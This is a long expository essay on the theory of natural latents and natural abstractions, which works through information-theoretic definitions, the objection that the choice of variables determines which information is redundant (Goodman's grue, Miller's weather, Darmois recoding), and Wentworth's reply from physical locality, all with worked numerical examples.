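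Information theorists studied the two halves of this condition separately in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner defined common information as the largest entropy of any variable that X1 and X2 each determine. As *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) explains, a maximal variable of this kind always exists, is unique up to relabelling, and determines all the others. Aaron Wyner defined common information as the smallest I(X1, X2; Λ) over all mediators Λ.

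These three quantities differ for the coin and its record. With a one-in-ten error rate, all four combinations of coin and record are possible, so any quantity that can be computed from either one alone must be a constant, and the Gács–Körner common information is zero. The mutual information is 0.53 bits. Wyner's common information is about 0.87 bits, obtained from a hidden bit that the coin and the record each copy with an error rate of about 5.3 per cent. In general, the mutual information is at least the Gács–Körner quantity and at most Wyner's. An exact natural latent exists if and only if all three are equal.

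Noise therefore nearly always rules out exact natural latents. As *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) points out, two variables with a joint normal distribution have no Gács–Körner common information unless they are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, their mutual information is about 2.8 bits, but no non-constant function of one exactly matches a function of the other. Anyone applying natural latents to measured quantities has to use the approximate version and hope that the errors are small.

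The errors are small when some details of a system fade quickly and others last. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case of a Markov chain in which, after T steps, one part of the state is almost certainly unchanged and the rest has been thoroughly scrambled. The unchanged part is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. This result applies to the second, slowly fading bit of the two-bit message, which the Telephone Theorem's infinite limit leaves out. Let X1 be the original message and X2 the message 100 links later. The second bit explains practically all the dependence between them, and its redundancy error is about 0.0015 bits.

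In other cases even an approximate natural latent may not exist. Suppose our collection of genomes includes those of two siblings with a mutation that nobody else has. A mediator has to account for the mutation, because the siblings' genomes share it in addition to what all human genomes share. But a redund can't include it, because it can't be inferred from the other genomes. Families, populations and sexes all create dependence of this kind, so "human" is not a natural latent over a list of individual people without further work, such as grouping them into large samples.

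Some useful concepts do not fit this definition. When a commenter asked whether a blob of random noise would count as an abstraction, Wentworth answered that any statistics the blobs share, such as their average and spread, would be the abstract information, and that if they share nothing, there is no abstraction. He expected to have to go beyond mutual information for mathematical concepts such as groups, though he guessed that most of the structure would carry over.

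### Latents that the observables don't determine

The coin's bias suggests a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that one batch give nearly as much information about the bias as both batches do, even if neither determines it. This means I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2) must both be small. Wentworth and Lorell call a mediator of this kind a stochastic natural latent, and one with small H(Λ | Xi) a deterministic natural latent. For Carol's coin, one batch gives about 4.4 bits about the bias and both give about 4.9. The error stays at about half a bit however long the batches are, while the total information keeps growing.

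Stochastic latents are more common but guarantee less. Bob's latent has to tell us nearly everything about the observables that Alice's does, but it no longer has to determine hers. Wentworth and Lorell found that this left an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout an earlier version of their paper. They wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors, so that they could write about deterministic latents without leaving anything out.

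This is easy to prove when there are no errors. The table must then have the block structure, and the block label is a deterministic natural latent. Any stochastic natural latent is that label with irrelevant noise added. The approximate case is much harder. They offered a bounty for a solution, then posted their own proof in August 2025 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists."

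One reader gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goosebumps. If you have seen the mirror, you might learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, and vice versa. In that case the temperature is a stochastic latent, because you still don't know its exact value. The deterministic latent would be roughly whether the room is at a temperature at which mirrors fog. Another reader noted that this works only if mirrors fog and goosebumps appear at about the same temperatures.

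Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the proof was flawed. One step assumed that a latent stays nearly redundant if we redraw it from the observables, and the argument for this was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* recovers a version of the step with a different measure of error, but that didn't fix the whole proof. A new proof followed on 11 August 2026.

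None of this affected the translatability theorem, which assumes a deterministic latent. The failed proof mattered for how many cases the theorem covers. If the new proof is right, the theorem applies to any case with a sufficiently good stochastic latent. This may not help much with Carol's coin, because half a bit is already a sizeable share of the 3.9 bits her batches have in common.

### The choice of observables

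Every result about natural latents starts from variables X1, ..., Xn. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Alice and Bob must agree on some way to break up what they observe. Whether this assumes too much depends on where the shared split comes from. The split doesn't have to follow space or time, although Wentworth and Lorell usually picture it that way. But the proof requires Bob's latent to mediate between the same two observables as Alice's.

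Wentworth and Lorell's example of a die with an unknown bias shows how much the error bounds depend on how we divide the data into observables. Suppose we roll the die 1,000 times and treat each roll as a separate observable. Strict redundancy fails badly because no one can work out a die's bias from a single roll. They use the weaker condition that any 999 rolls give about the same estimate as all 1,000, but their bound is still poor because it grows with the number of observables. An error of a hundredth of a bit per roll could add up to ten bits. If we instead treat the first 500 rolls as X1 and the last 500 as X2, each half gives a good estimate, and they expect much better bounds. They recommend this kind of grouping in general, which is the same remedy as using larger patches of the gear.

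Grouping can also change which latent we find. Suppose somebody swaps the die for an unrelated one after 500 of 1,000 rolls. The first and second halves of the rolls are then independent, so the only natural latent between them is a trivial one that contains no information. If we instead put the odd-numbered rolls in one group and the even-numbered rolls in the other, each group contains 250 rolls of each die, and the natural latent is approximately the pair of biases. The joint distribution over the rolls is the same in both cases. Grouping leaves every roll intact, whereas a redescription can mix the original variables together and remove the redundancy altogether.

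## The objection that choosing variables already carves the world

Jenner and colleagues object that all the program's definitions depend on a choice of variables. Resampling, mediation and information at a distance all start from a list of separate variables. Wentworth told them about an unpublished version of the Telephone Theorem that doesn't need a graph, but it still needs variables. The choice matters because different variables can lead to different abstractions. Some simple redescriptions preserve all information about the total state but completely change which information is redundant.

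Copying or combining variables is enough to change what resampling preserves. If we list every patch of the gear twice, resampling preserves the motion of every atom, because each copy restores the other. If we treat the whole gear as a single variable, the first resampling erases everything. We could perhaps prevent both by banning duplicates and requiring a minimum number of variables, but a rule against mixing variables together is harder to find.

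*Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, by the philosopher Peter Spirtes, contrasts mixing variables with harmless relabelling. Recording someone's height in feet instead of inches is relabelling and changes only the numbers. Replacing height and weight with height plus weight and height minus weight is mixing. Anyone who knows the sum and the difference can recover the height and the weight, but each new variable depends on both of the old ones. Mixing can greatly change the mutual information between variables, which relabelling the values of one variable at a time never does.

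### Two particles and two bits

Jenner and colleagues imagine two particles on a line. Their positions are either both positive or both negative, so each particle's position reveals the sign of the other's. We could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and separation, which in their example removes the redundant information. Physicists often use both descriptions, and Jenner and colleagues see no clear reason to call either one right.

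How much shared information disappears depends on the distribution. Suppose the particles have equal masses, a coin toss decides the side, and each particle is then equally likely to be anywhere within a metre of the origin on that side. The two positions share exactly one bit, the side. The separation is independent of the side, but it shares about 0.44 bits with the centre of mass, because the particles must be close together whenever their centre of mass is near the origin or nearly a metre from it.

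When the variables are bits, changing how we describe them can remove all the shared information. A fair coin toss and a perfect record of it share one bit, and the toss is a natural latent between them. If we instead describe the same situation by the toss and whether the record is correct, the second variable never changes, so it can't share information with anything. The only natural latent between the new variables is a constant.

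The same redescription works when the record is wrong one time in ten. Here are the four possible states again, with columns for whether the record is correct instead of what it reads:

| | Record correct | Record wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Coin shows tails | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The new table is the original with the two numbers in the bottom row swapped. Its rows are identical, so the variables are independent and the shared information has fallen from 0.53 bits to zero. The reverse redescription turns a fair bit and an unrelated event that happens one time in ten into two variables that share 0.53 bits. Apart from relabelling, there are only three ways to describe four states with two yes-or-no variables. Here the coin and the record share 0.53 bits, while the correctness of the record shares no information with either.

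Continuous variables behave the same way. Suppose two positions X1 and X2 have a joint normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. They share −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.2 bits. The covariance of their sum and difference is Var(X1) − Var(X2), which is zero because the variances are equal. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the sum and difference share no information.

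Spirtes gives an opposite example, in which changing the variables creates dependence. The positions of two particles, X1 and X2, are independent, and each has a variance of 1. He defines C = 2X1 + X2 and D = X1 + 2X2. The new variables each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. They have about 0.74 bits of mutual information, while the positions have none.

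All of these redescriptions keep the formerly redundant information in the total state, but the coin toss now appears in only one variable. We could likewise describe the gear by its overall rotation speed and a very long list of variables for how its atoms move relative to that rotation. The speed would then be one variable among many, and we could no longer distinguish it from the others by its redundancy.

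Information at a distance depends just as much on the choice of variables. In the chain of noisy copies of a coin toss, we can replace each later bit with a variable for whether the copyist made an error at that link. The toss and the errors are all independent, so the toss shares no information with the errors. This is true even if the copying is perfect and every later bit in the original chain equals the toss.

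### The general construction

A method known as the Darmois construction, after the French statistician Georges Darmois, can remove all the dependence from any continuous joint distribution that has a density. It replaces each variable with a percentile:

1. Replace X1 with U1, the probability that X1 would be at or below its actual value.
2. Replace X2 with U2, the probability that X2 would be at or below its actual value given the value of X1.
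3. Continue down the list, so that Ui = P(Xi ≤ xi | x1, ..., xi−1).

Suppose the two normal positions with a correlation of 0.9 each have a variance of 1, and both particles are at position 1. Then U1 is 0.84, because 84 per cent of the distribution of X1 lies below 1. Given that X1 is 1, X2 has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.44, so a value of 1 is only slightly above the mean and U2 is 0.59.

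Whatever values the earlier variables have, the next percentile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the percentiles are all independent. We also lose no information. Given the percentiles, we can look up the value of X1, use it to find the distribution of X2, look up the value of X2, and so on. (This can fail for some states, but their total probability is zero.)

We can also run the construction in reverse, starting from independent percentiles and building any joint distribution that has a density and the same number of variables. We can therefore turn any such distribution into any other. If a gear and a gas need the same number of variables, some redescription of the gear's atoms has exactly the joint distribution of the gas's atoms. Similarly, we can redescribe two continuous variables that share no information as two variables that share ten bits or a thousand.

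Discrete distributions are less flexible, because a redescription can only rearrange a fixed list of probabilities. If four states have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, no two yes-or-no variables that together identify the state are exactly independent. The variables share between 0.006 and 0.125 bits of information, depending on how we arrange the states. But the physical quantities in the gear example are continuous, so this restriction helps little there.

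Most variables produced by the Darmois construction are very strange. In the gear, the percentile for the last atom would depend on the exact state of every atom before it in the list, and listing the atoms in a different order would give different variables. But ordinary variables like the centre of mass and the separation can also change the redundant information, so ignoring the strange ones would not answer the objection.

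### What the objection establishes

Suppose we know only which total states of a system are possible and how probable each one is. Then the questions of which information is redundant and whether a natural latent exists have no answer.

This limits the use of Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem for two minds that divide up the world differently. Suppose Alice describes a coin toss by the toss and its record, while Bob describes it by the toss and whether the record is correct. They assign the same probability to every total state. Alice needs a latent to explain why her variables depend on each other, but Bob's variables are independent, so he needs none. The theorem doesn't apply because they don't share observables. Bob would still understand Alice's latent, since it is one of his variables. But if he described a gear with Darmois variables, her latent might be a function of all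 of them that is too complicated for him to understand.

The objection also weakens Wentworth's remark that we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional. If someone picks the chunks for that purpose, the small summaries result partly from that choice and provide less evidence about the world.

We also can't choose the variables by the amount of redundancy alone. Shared information has no maximum in the continuous case, so we can't pick the description with the most. We can always find a description with no shared information, but then there are no abstractions to find.

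Some variable choices may still be better than others. The distances between cities aren't arbitrary, even though a list of cities doesn't determine them. Similarly, something about the world could single out certain variables, and Wentworth argues that physical locality does. Others have tried to recover the variables from data by adding assumptions. Jenner and colleagues accept that many practical problems may have one intuitively right choice of variables, but they consider this extremely speculative and know of no good theory for finding it.

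### Examples that start from a concept

In several of the program's examples, someone has already used a concept to choose the variables. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* considers the genomes of random humans. To assemble this data, someone has to know which organisms are human and align their sequences so that corresponding positions match. The calculation then finds what human genomes have in common, but it doesn't show why humans should be grouped together. The same calculation on the genomes of random mammals would find what mammals have in common.

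The pencil example has the same problem. To learn from one pencil what the others are made of, an observer has to look in places that contain pencils. If the variables were instead the contents of pencil-sized boxes at random places on Earth, nearly all the boxes would contain air, rock or water. A natural latent over them couldn't include what pencils are made of, because each variable has to determine the latent by itself.

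Resampling might do better, because when we redraw one box, some of the others could still contain pencils. But the joint distribution would have to connect the contents of boxes that hold the same kind of thing, and this connection is most of what we wanted to explain. Wentworth seems to have been aware of this gap, since at the end of the post he leaves "recognizing 'pencils' as a kind of object" to a later version of the theory for models without locality.

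The gear example requires less prior knowledge, but we still have to know that all the patches are on one gear, and we need a patch's distance from the axis to calculate rotation speed from its velocity. We could instead cover the whole gearbox with a grid of patches without knowing where the gears were. The patches on one gear would move together in a way that patches on the housing wouldn't, so their correlations could help us find the gear's edges. We would still have to choose the grid, but that requires only a concept of place, not of a gear.

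A method that derives new concepts from old ones could still explain a lot about how people learn. But it can't explain why people have the concept "pencil" if it only works after someone has picked out the pencils.

### Grue emeralds

Philosophers faced similar problems long before the natural abstraction program. The best known comes from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. All the emeralds anyone has examined so far are green, so they are also grue. The problem is to explain why they support the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green more than the prediction that those emeralds will be grue, and therefore blue.

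Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is a reason to suspect it only if we start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

Grue is the same kind of redescription as the one for the coin and its record. Suppose all emeralds are green and people examine half of them before the date. Colour and time of examination then share no information, because colour doesn't vary between emeralds. But the emeralds examined before the date are grue and the rest are bleen, so whether an emerald is grue shares one bit with its time of examination.

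Goodman's problem concerns prediction, since people who project "green" and people who project "grue" expect future emeralds to be different colors. Alice and Bob agree on every prediction, but their different variables give them different redundant information. So even if we solved Goodman's problem completely and knew which joint distribution to believe, we might not know how to split the world into variables.

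Goodman's own solution was that people are entitled to project "green" because they have often used it in successful predictions, while nobody has used "grue" this way. This would be little help to someone who expects very different minds to converge on the same abstractions, because a mind with a different history could have different well-established words.

### Minnesotan weather

David Miller's weather example, from 1974, matches the redescription of the bits even more closely. Karl Popper wanted to explain how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, and Pavel Tichý suggested counting mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with weather that is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. If it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, the theory that it is cold, rainy and windy contains one mistake, while the theory that it is cold, dry and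 still contains three and so seems further from the truth.

Miller replaced "rainy" and "windy" with two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry. It is "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Whoever knows whether the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the two vocabularies describe the same eight states. Since the actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, the mistakes are now:

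| Theory | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

The ranking has reversed. "Minnesotan" means that the answers to two yes-or-no questions match, just as a record is correct when it matches the coin. Both measures depend on how we divide a state into parts, because Tichý's measure counts the parts a theory gets wrong and redundancy measures what the parts have in common.

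The Stanford entry calls this "translation variance" and lists it as one of the three main problems for accounts of this kind. Most people would still say that it is more sensible to report rain than Minnesotan weather. Miller's challenge is to justify this preference without assuming that our vocabulary is the right one.

### Natural properties

David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The most natural are the properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more easily we can define them from the fundamental ones. This breaks Goodman's symmetry, because we have to start with physics rather than choose between starting with "green" and starting with "grue". From physics, "green" should be easier to define, since its definition doesn't need a date.

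Natural abstraction research could accept this answer without becoming circular. It would take the natural low-level properties as given and try to explain which high-level ones matter. That explanation would still be valuable, because the length of a concept's low-level definition is a poor guide to its usefulness. "Pencil" is a useful concept, even though defining it in terms of masses and charges would take an enormously long description. The total charge of every third atom in a room is useless, although it can be defined briefly.

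Lewis's answer less clearly settles the case of the two particles. We can define the sum and difference from the positions in a few symbols, and the positions from the sum and difference just as easily. Only physics could determine which pair is fundamental, but physicists use both.

*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) argues that natural properties are unhelpful to working scientists. Nobody has the final physics that would list them, so philosophers have to rely on intuitions about what is natural. Biologists would also have to reduce their concepts to physics before judging how natural those concepts are.

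Rice also discusses Robert Batterman's attempt to base naturalness on a result in physics, the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which relates the random fluctuations of a system in equilibrium to its response to being disturbed. Batterman argues that because of this theorem, certain quantities at scales between single atoms and whole objects are the right variables for predicting how materials behave. Rice agrees that the theorem is important in the physics of many-particle systems but doubts that we can learn much from it elsewhere. Biologists choose variables using some of the same mathematical techniques, and there is little hope of showing that these variables are natural.

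### Variable choice in causal explanation

Scientists can also draw the wrong causal conclusions by choosing the wrong variables. Spirtes gives the example of total cholesterol, which early tests measured. Researchers later separated it into LDL, which they linked to heart attacks, and HDL, which they thought prevented them. Measuring only the total had hidden these opposite effects. Spirtes wonders whether psychological traits such as extraversion are similar mixtures, and whether brain researchers group small regions of the brain correctly.

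Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that many methods of causal inference reach different conclusions about the same system when researchers use different variables. He assumes that some choices are still better than others and looks for criteria. One criterion is that researchers should be able, at least in principle, to change each variable independently of the others. Another is that the variables should satisfy the causal Markov condition, which implies that two variables are independent if neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

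The criterion of independent change does little to rule out mixtures. Suppose Spirtes's two particles are at positions 2 and 3, so that C is 7 and D is 8. If we move the first particle to 0 and leave the second alone, C becomes 3 and D becomes 6. If we instead start from the original positions and reduce C from 7 to 4 while keeping D at 8, the first particle has to move from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4. In both cases, a change to a single variable in one description looks more complicated in the other, where both variables change.

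Spirtes accepts that the positions look more like the real variables than their mixtures do. The particles are in different places, so changing C alone would require a coordinated change in both places at once. But he points out that many scientific variables, such as GDP and inflation, don't occupy separate places, so location gives no reason to prefer them to their mixtures.

The causal Markov condition does distinguish the two descriptions in Spirtes's example. C and D are correlated, but neither causes the other, and they have no hidden common cause. The positions can't be a common cause, because C and D are another way of describing the positions at the same moment. Someone who measured only C and D could look for a common cause that doesn't exist. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (2022) proposes a way to detect badly defined variables by representing data as independent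 components.

The condition is less helpful when we don't already know the causes. Suppose two quantities are correlated and neither causes the other. They might have a common cause, or they might be mixtures of independent quantities, and the correlation is the same in both cases. A natural latent could therefore correspond to a real common cause, as the coin toss does for two clerks' records, or be a side effect of how someone chose the variables.

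### The pecking pigeon

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) shows how hard it is to exclude bad variables with general rules. On Woodward's theory, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, and a variable can be anything with at least two values. Franklin-Hall's main example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets and pecks at a scarlet one. Woodward judges that the target's being red explains the peck better than its being scarlet, because different values of a good explanatory variable should correspond to different effects.

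Whether a variable passes this test depends on its other value. "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target, which isn't scarlet. But "scarlet or cyan" passes just as well as "red or not red", because the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan.

We could exclude "scarlet or cyan" by requiring the values to cover all the possibilities. But the pigeon might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The new rule then favours a variable that no scientist would use to explain the pecking, with one value for "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" and another for none of these.

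Franklin-Hall then tries adding a preference for relationships that hold under a wide range of background conditions. This seems to favour the red target, which needs only adequate light and a working visual system, whereas the long list also needs the conditions under which food and the other causes work. But we can write the necessary conditions into the variable, as in "a red target in adequate light, or food in moving air, or ...". This even more bizarre variable satisfies all the rules. Banning variables that contain "or" wouldn't solve this problem. Franklin-Hall notes that whether a variable contains "or" depends on the language. In Goodman's example, someone who speaks of "grue" and "bleen" needs an "or" to define "green".

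To pick out a sensible set of low-level variables, a rule has to use some fact about them besides their probabilities. The Darmois construction can produce any continuous joint distribution, so some bizarre set of variables will have exactly the same probabilities as the sensible set and will satisfy any rule based only on probabilities equally well.

Franklin-Hall considers two sources for such a fact. One is Lewis's natural properties, although she worries that philosophers would copy the list of natural properties from the variables scientists already use. The other is human interests and abilities. John Campbell, for example, prefers variables that people can currently manipulate. This would favour explaining someone's behaviour by their beliefs rather than their neurons, since beliefs are easier to change, by talking to the person. Rice similarly argues that scientists mostly choose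 among the variables that their instruments, data and mathematics allow them to use. He concludes that even the variables in our best models may be only the best of those available.

Choosing variables based on human abilities would make abstractions depend on who is choosing, which is awkward for a theory meant to apply to all minds. Woodward's approach also depends on a goal, since he judges variables by how well they serve causal explanation. But this goal is much less specific to humans, because any agent that acts on the world has a reason to learn what its actions will change.

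## The reply that locality fixes the variables

Wentworth answered Jenner and colleagues by appealing to physics. An event directly affects only what is nearby, and he thinks this strongly favours splitting the world into patches of spacetime. We still have to choose how to describe the inside of each patch, but he argued that this choice doesn't affect the abstractions. He expected locality to be more than enough to make different minds converge.

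### Why patches?

Patches let us understand one part of the world without understanding the rest of the universe, an advantage of locality that *Abstractions as Redundant Information* points out. We would lose this advantage with Darmois variables, because tapping the first atom in the list could immediately change the variables for atoms on the far side of the gear.

Locality also settles some of the earlier examples, such as the coin and its written record. How the coin landed is a fact about one place and what is written in the record is a fact about another, but whether the record is correct depends on both. Wentworth's example of a bad choice is a set of variables that blends the states of five patches that are far apart. He adds that an agent's senses wouldn't normally blend them.

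In Miller's weather example, however, locality gives no reason to prefer "rainy" to "Minnesotan", because heat, rain and wind in one town all belong to the same patch. Wentworth can reply that no reason is needed, because if each town's total weather is one variable, one town's weather gives the same amount of information about another's in either vocabulary.

### Recoding each patch separately

This is easy to prove in general. Suppose we replace each variable Xi with Yi = gi(Xi), where every gi is invertible. The gi can differ from patch to patch. One patch's velocities might be in metres per second and another's in miles per hour, while a third patch's variables might mix its velocities with its positions.

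If the variables are discrete, each combination of new values corresponds to exactly one combination of old values and has the same probability:

P(y1, ..., yn) = P(x1, ..., xn), where yi = gi(xi)

The same holds for each variable on its own, and for the probabilities given any value of a latent Λ. It follows that:

1. Mutual information stays the same. It is a sum over the cells of the probability table, Σ P(x1, x2) log₂ [P(x1, x2) / (P(x1)P(x2))], and the recoding only reorders the rows and columns.
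2. Mediation stays the same. If P(x1, ..., xn | λ) is the product of the separate P(xi | λ), then P(y1, ..., yn | λ) is the product of the separate P(yi | λ).
3. Redundancy stays the same. If Λ = fi(Xi), then Λ = fi(gi⁻¹(Yi)), so each new variable still determines Λ.

For continuous variables, a smooth recoding rescales the probability densities, but the scaling factors for X1 and X2 appear in both the numerator and denominator of the fraction inside the logarithm, so they cancel. The approximation errors don't change either, since Xi and Yi determine each other and so H(Λ | Yi) = H(Λ | Xi). Resampling preserves the same information because redrawing Yi is the same as redrawing Xi and then recoding it.

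Wentworth is therefore right that the description of each patch doesn't matter, as long as the patches themselves stay the same. Physicists who try to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction (the separate "worlds" of many-worlds quantum mechanics) also have to choose variables. Several of them likewise want a definition that allows any change of description within a patch of space but not changes that mix patches.

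### The centre of mass

Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He took Wentworth to mean that any reasonable redescription breaks up into local ones that each involve only a few variables. But physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's offset from it. That redescription seemed reasonable to Jenner, even though it involves all the particles at once.

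Wentworth counts a wooden chair's position as a natural latent over the chair's parts, because someone who knows the chair's shape and sees where one part is and which way it faces can work out where all the others are. If we instead describe each atom by its offset from the centre of mass, the offsets reveal the chair's shape and orientation but not its location, which now appears only in the centre of mass. The physics of the chair is no less local in these variables. If nothing outside pushes on the chair, the offsets obey the same equations as the positions did, and each atom's offset still responds only to those of nearby atoms.

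Locality favours positions over offsets only once we include the rest of the room. If someone kicks one leg of the chair, the atoms in the backrest stay where they are until the disturbance has travelled through the wood. But the centre of mass starts to move straight away, so every atom's offset from it starts to change too, even in parts of the chair the disturbance has not reached.

So Wentworth could say that the centre of mass is a useful variable but not a low-level one. It looks like the kind of summary his theory should derive, and to calculate it we already have to know which atoms belong to the chair. This seems a good answer for objects that interact with their surroundings, as nearly all the objects people talk about do.

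### Mixing a few neighbours

Wentworth concedes that two variables can be closely linked to each other and independent of everything else, like a coin toss and a perfect record of it. If we resample these variables one at a time, the result of the toss is preserved forever. But if we describe the pair by the toss and whether the record is correct, the first resampling of the toss erases its result. Wentworth's remedy is to resample small sets of variables together. Resampling both variables at once erases the result under either description, so the two descriptions agree.

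Jenner doubted that this works in a finite system. He thought that even if we redraw several variables at once, recoding fewer variables than we redraw could sometimes change what survives. Neither of them worked through an example, but four bits are enough to make one.

Suppose four bits are all perfect copies of one fair coin toss. The toss is a natural latent, because each bit reveals it and nothing else links them. Now we recode the bits in two separate pairs, replacing each pair with its first bit and a bit for whether the two differ:

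| | Original bits | Recoded bits |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Coin shows tails | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The recoded bits have no natural latent. The second bit never changes, so it can determine only a constant, and a constant can't explain why the first and third bits always agree. The recoded bits have no approximate natural latent either, because the mediation and redundancy errors of any latent add up to at least one bit.

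Jenner was also right about resampling. If we redraw any three of the original bits at once, the remaining one still records the toss. Although the recoding mixed only two bits at a time, redrawing three of the recoded bits loses the toss whenever the remaining bit is one of the constants.

Treating the first two recoded bits as one variable and the last two as another restores the natural latent, because each variable then reveals the toss. The invariance proof guarantees this, since the recoding now happens inside each variable. Resampling also works if we redraw one of these pairs at a time. This is similar to Wentworth's remedy, but we have to redraw the right pairs.

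For resampling, the difficulty shrinks in large systems. Recoding a million copies of the toss in pairs still leaves half a million copies, so redrawing a thousand variables at once can't erase them all. Natural latents need the grouping however many copies there are, because a single constant violates strict redundancy.

### Many overlapping steps

Grouping can't fix Jenner's other worry, that many small recodings of overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to one that involves a large number of variables.

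Suppose the first of 100 bits is a fair coin toss and each later bit copies the one before it with a 0.1 per cent chance of error. The last bit matches the first about 91 per cent of the time, so the two share about 0.56 bits of information. Now we replace the last bit with 1 if it differs from the 99th and 0 if it doesn't, then do the same to the 99th using the 98th, and so on back to the second. Each step involves only two neighbouring bits, and so does undoing it.

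The new variables are the first bit and the 99 copying errors, or flips, which are all independent, as in the earlier chain of noisy copies. The first 50 of the original bits share about 0.99 bits of information with the last 50, but separate groups of the new variables share none, however large they are.

Each new variable depends on at most two adjacent bits, so the recoding is local in one direction. But to recover the hundredth bit we need the first bit and all 99 flips. Wentworth's reply therefore excludes the flips only if locality must hold in both directions, so that each new variable depends only on nearby old variables and each old variable depends only on nearby new ones. The centre of mass also fails this test, because it depends on every particle.

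Two-way locality preserves many natural latents. Suppose no variable in either description depends on anything more than r places away in the other. A stretch of new variables then determines all the old variables in that stretch, except perhaps those within r places of its ends. If the middle of the old stretch reveals a latent, the new stretch does too. Conversely, the old variables in a stretch, together with r more at each end, determine the new variables in it. So if two of these extended stretches are independent given a latent, the new stretches are too. A natural latent therefore survives the recoding if its two conditions hold with a margin of r places at each end. For the flips, r is 99, so a row of 100 bits is too short to leave that margin.

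The locality requirement has to refer to distances in space. Requiring only that each variable interact directly with few others would favour the flips over the original bits, because the flips don't interact at all. Relying on distances leaves open whether anyone could discover the right ones without already having the right variables.

### Which patches?

Even if we accept that the variables should be patches of space, we still have to choose their size. Wentworth discusses a standard model of a magnet, the Ising model, in which tiny magnets on a grid tend to point the same way as their neighbours. When this tendency is strong, most of them point in one direction. That direction is approximately a natural latent over large chunks of the grid with wide gaps between them, but not over the individual magnets, because neighbours influence each other in ways it doesn't explain and some magnets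 point the opposite way. Wentworth says that many choices of chunks usually lead to about the same latent. But we have to know how large and how far apart to make the chunks, and the variables then leave out the magnets in the gaps.

For some concepts, no size of patch seems right. A commenter pointed out to Wentworth that an atom in a given state could be part of a dog, a cat or an elephant. Larger pieces help with a dog, particularly if they contain DNA, but a precisely built nanomachine might have no small piece that reveals what the whole machine is doing. Wentworth agreed that "dog" is not redundant over single atoms. He suggested asking whether most random samples of, say, 2 per cent of the atoms would be enough to recognize a dog, though he knew that the obvious way to make this precise fails. The atoms in such a sample would be scattered throughout the dog, so locality wouldn't pick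 out these groups even if they were enough to recognize it.

We also have to choose which patches to include. Suppose two cylinders of gas have pistons that push against each other until their pressures are equal, while their temperatures stay different. Wentworth's natural latent is the pressure if the variables are the two whole cylinders, but the pressure and the cylinder's temperature if they are chunks within one cylinder. If we list chunks from both cylinders together, there is no natural latent, because chunks in the same cylinder share a temperature that can't be inferred from chunks in the other.

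The exact boundaries of the patches matter less. A commenter on *The Lightcone Theorem* objected that we can draw its regions' boundaries anywhere, so different people might arrive at different abstractions. Wentworth hoped that different boundaries would give approximately the same summary, at least when T is large enough.

For natural latents, we can often justify this hope. Suppose Alice and Bob each pick out two large chunks of a gas but draw different boundaries. Bob's two chunks are independent given his latent, so any parts of them are too. Now consider the overlap between Alice's and Bob's first chunks, and the overlap between their second chunks. If each overlap is large enough to determine Alice's latent, then her latent is a redund over the two overlaps. Bob's latent is a mediator between them, so it must determine hers. At equilibrium, any sizeable overlap is enough to determine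 the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also let the two agents disagree about other observables, so Alice and Bob don't need a shared grid that covers the whole world.

It matters more whether the patches stay in place or move with the material. For example, a wooden block ten cells long might lie anywhere in a row of 100 cells, with all 91 possible positions equally likely. Specifying its position takes about 6.5 bits. If the variables are the locations of ten labelled pieces of the block, we can work out the block's position from any one piece, so the position is a natural latent. If the variables are the 100 cells, and each records only whether it contains wood or air, a cell in the middle of the row provides about half a bit of information about the position. It usually contains air, which only rules out the positions where the block would cover that cell. The cells have no exact natural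 latent, and merging them into larger regions doesn't help much, since a large region of air is nearly as uninformative.

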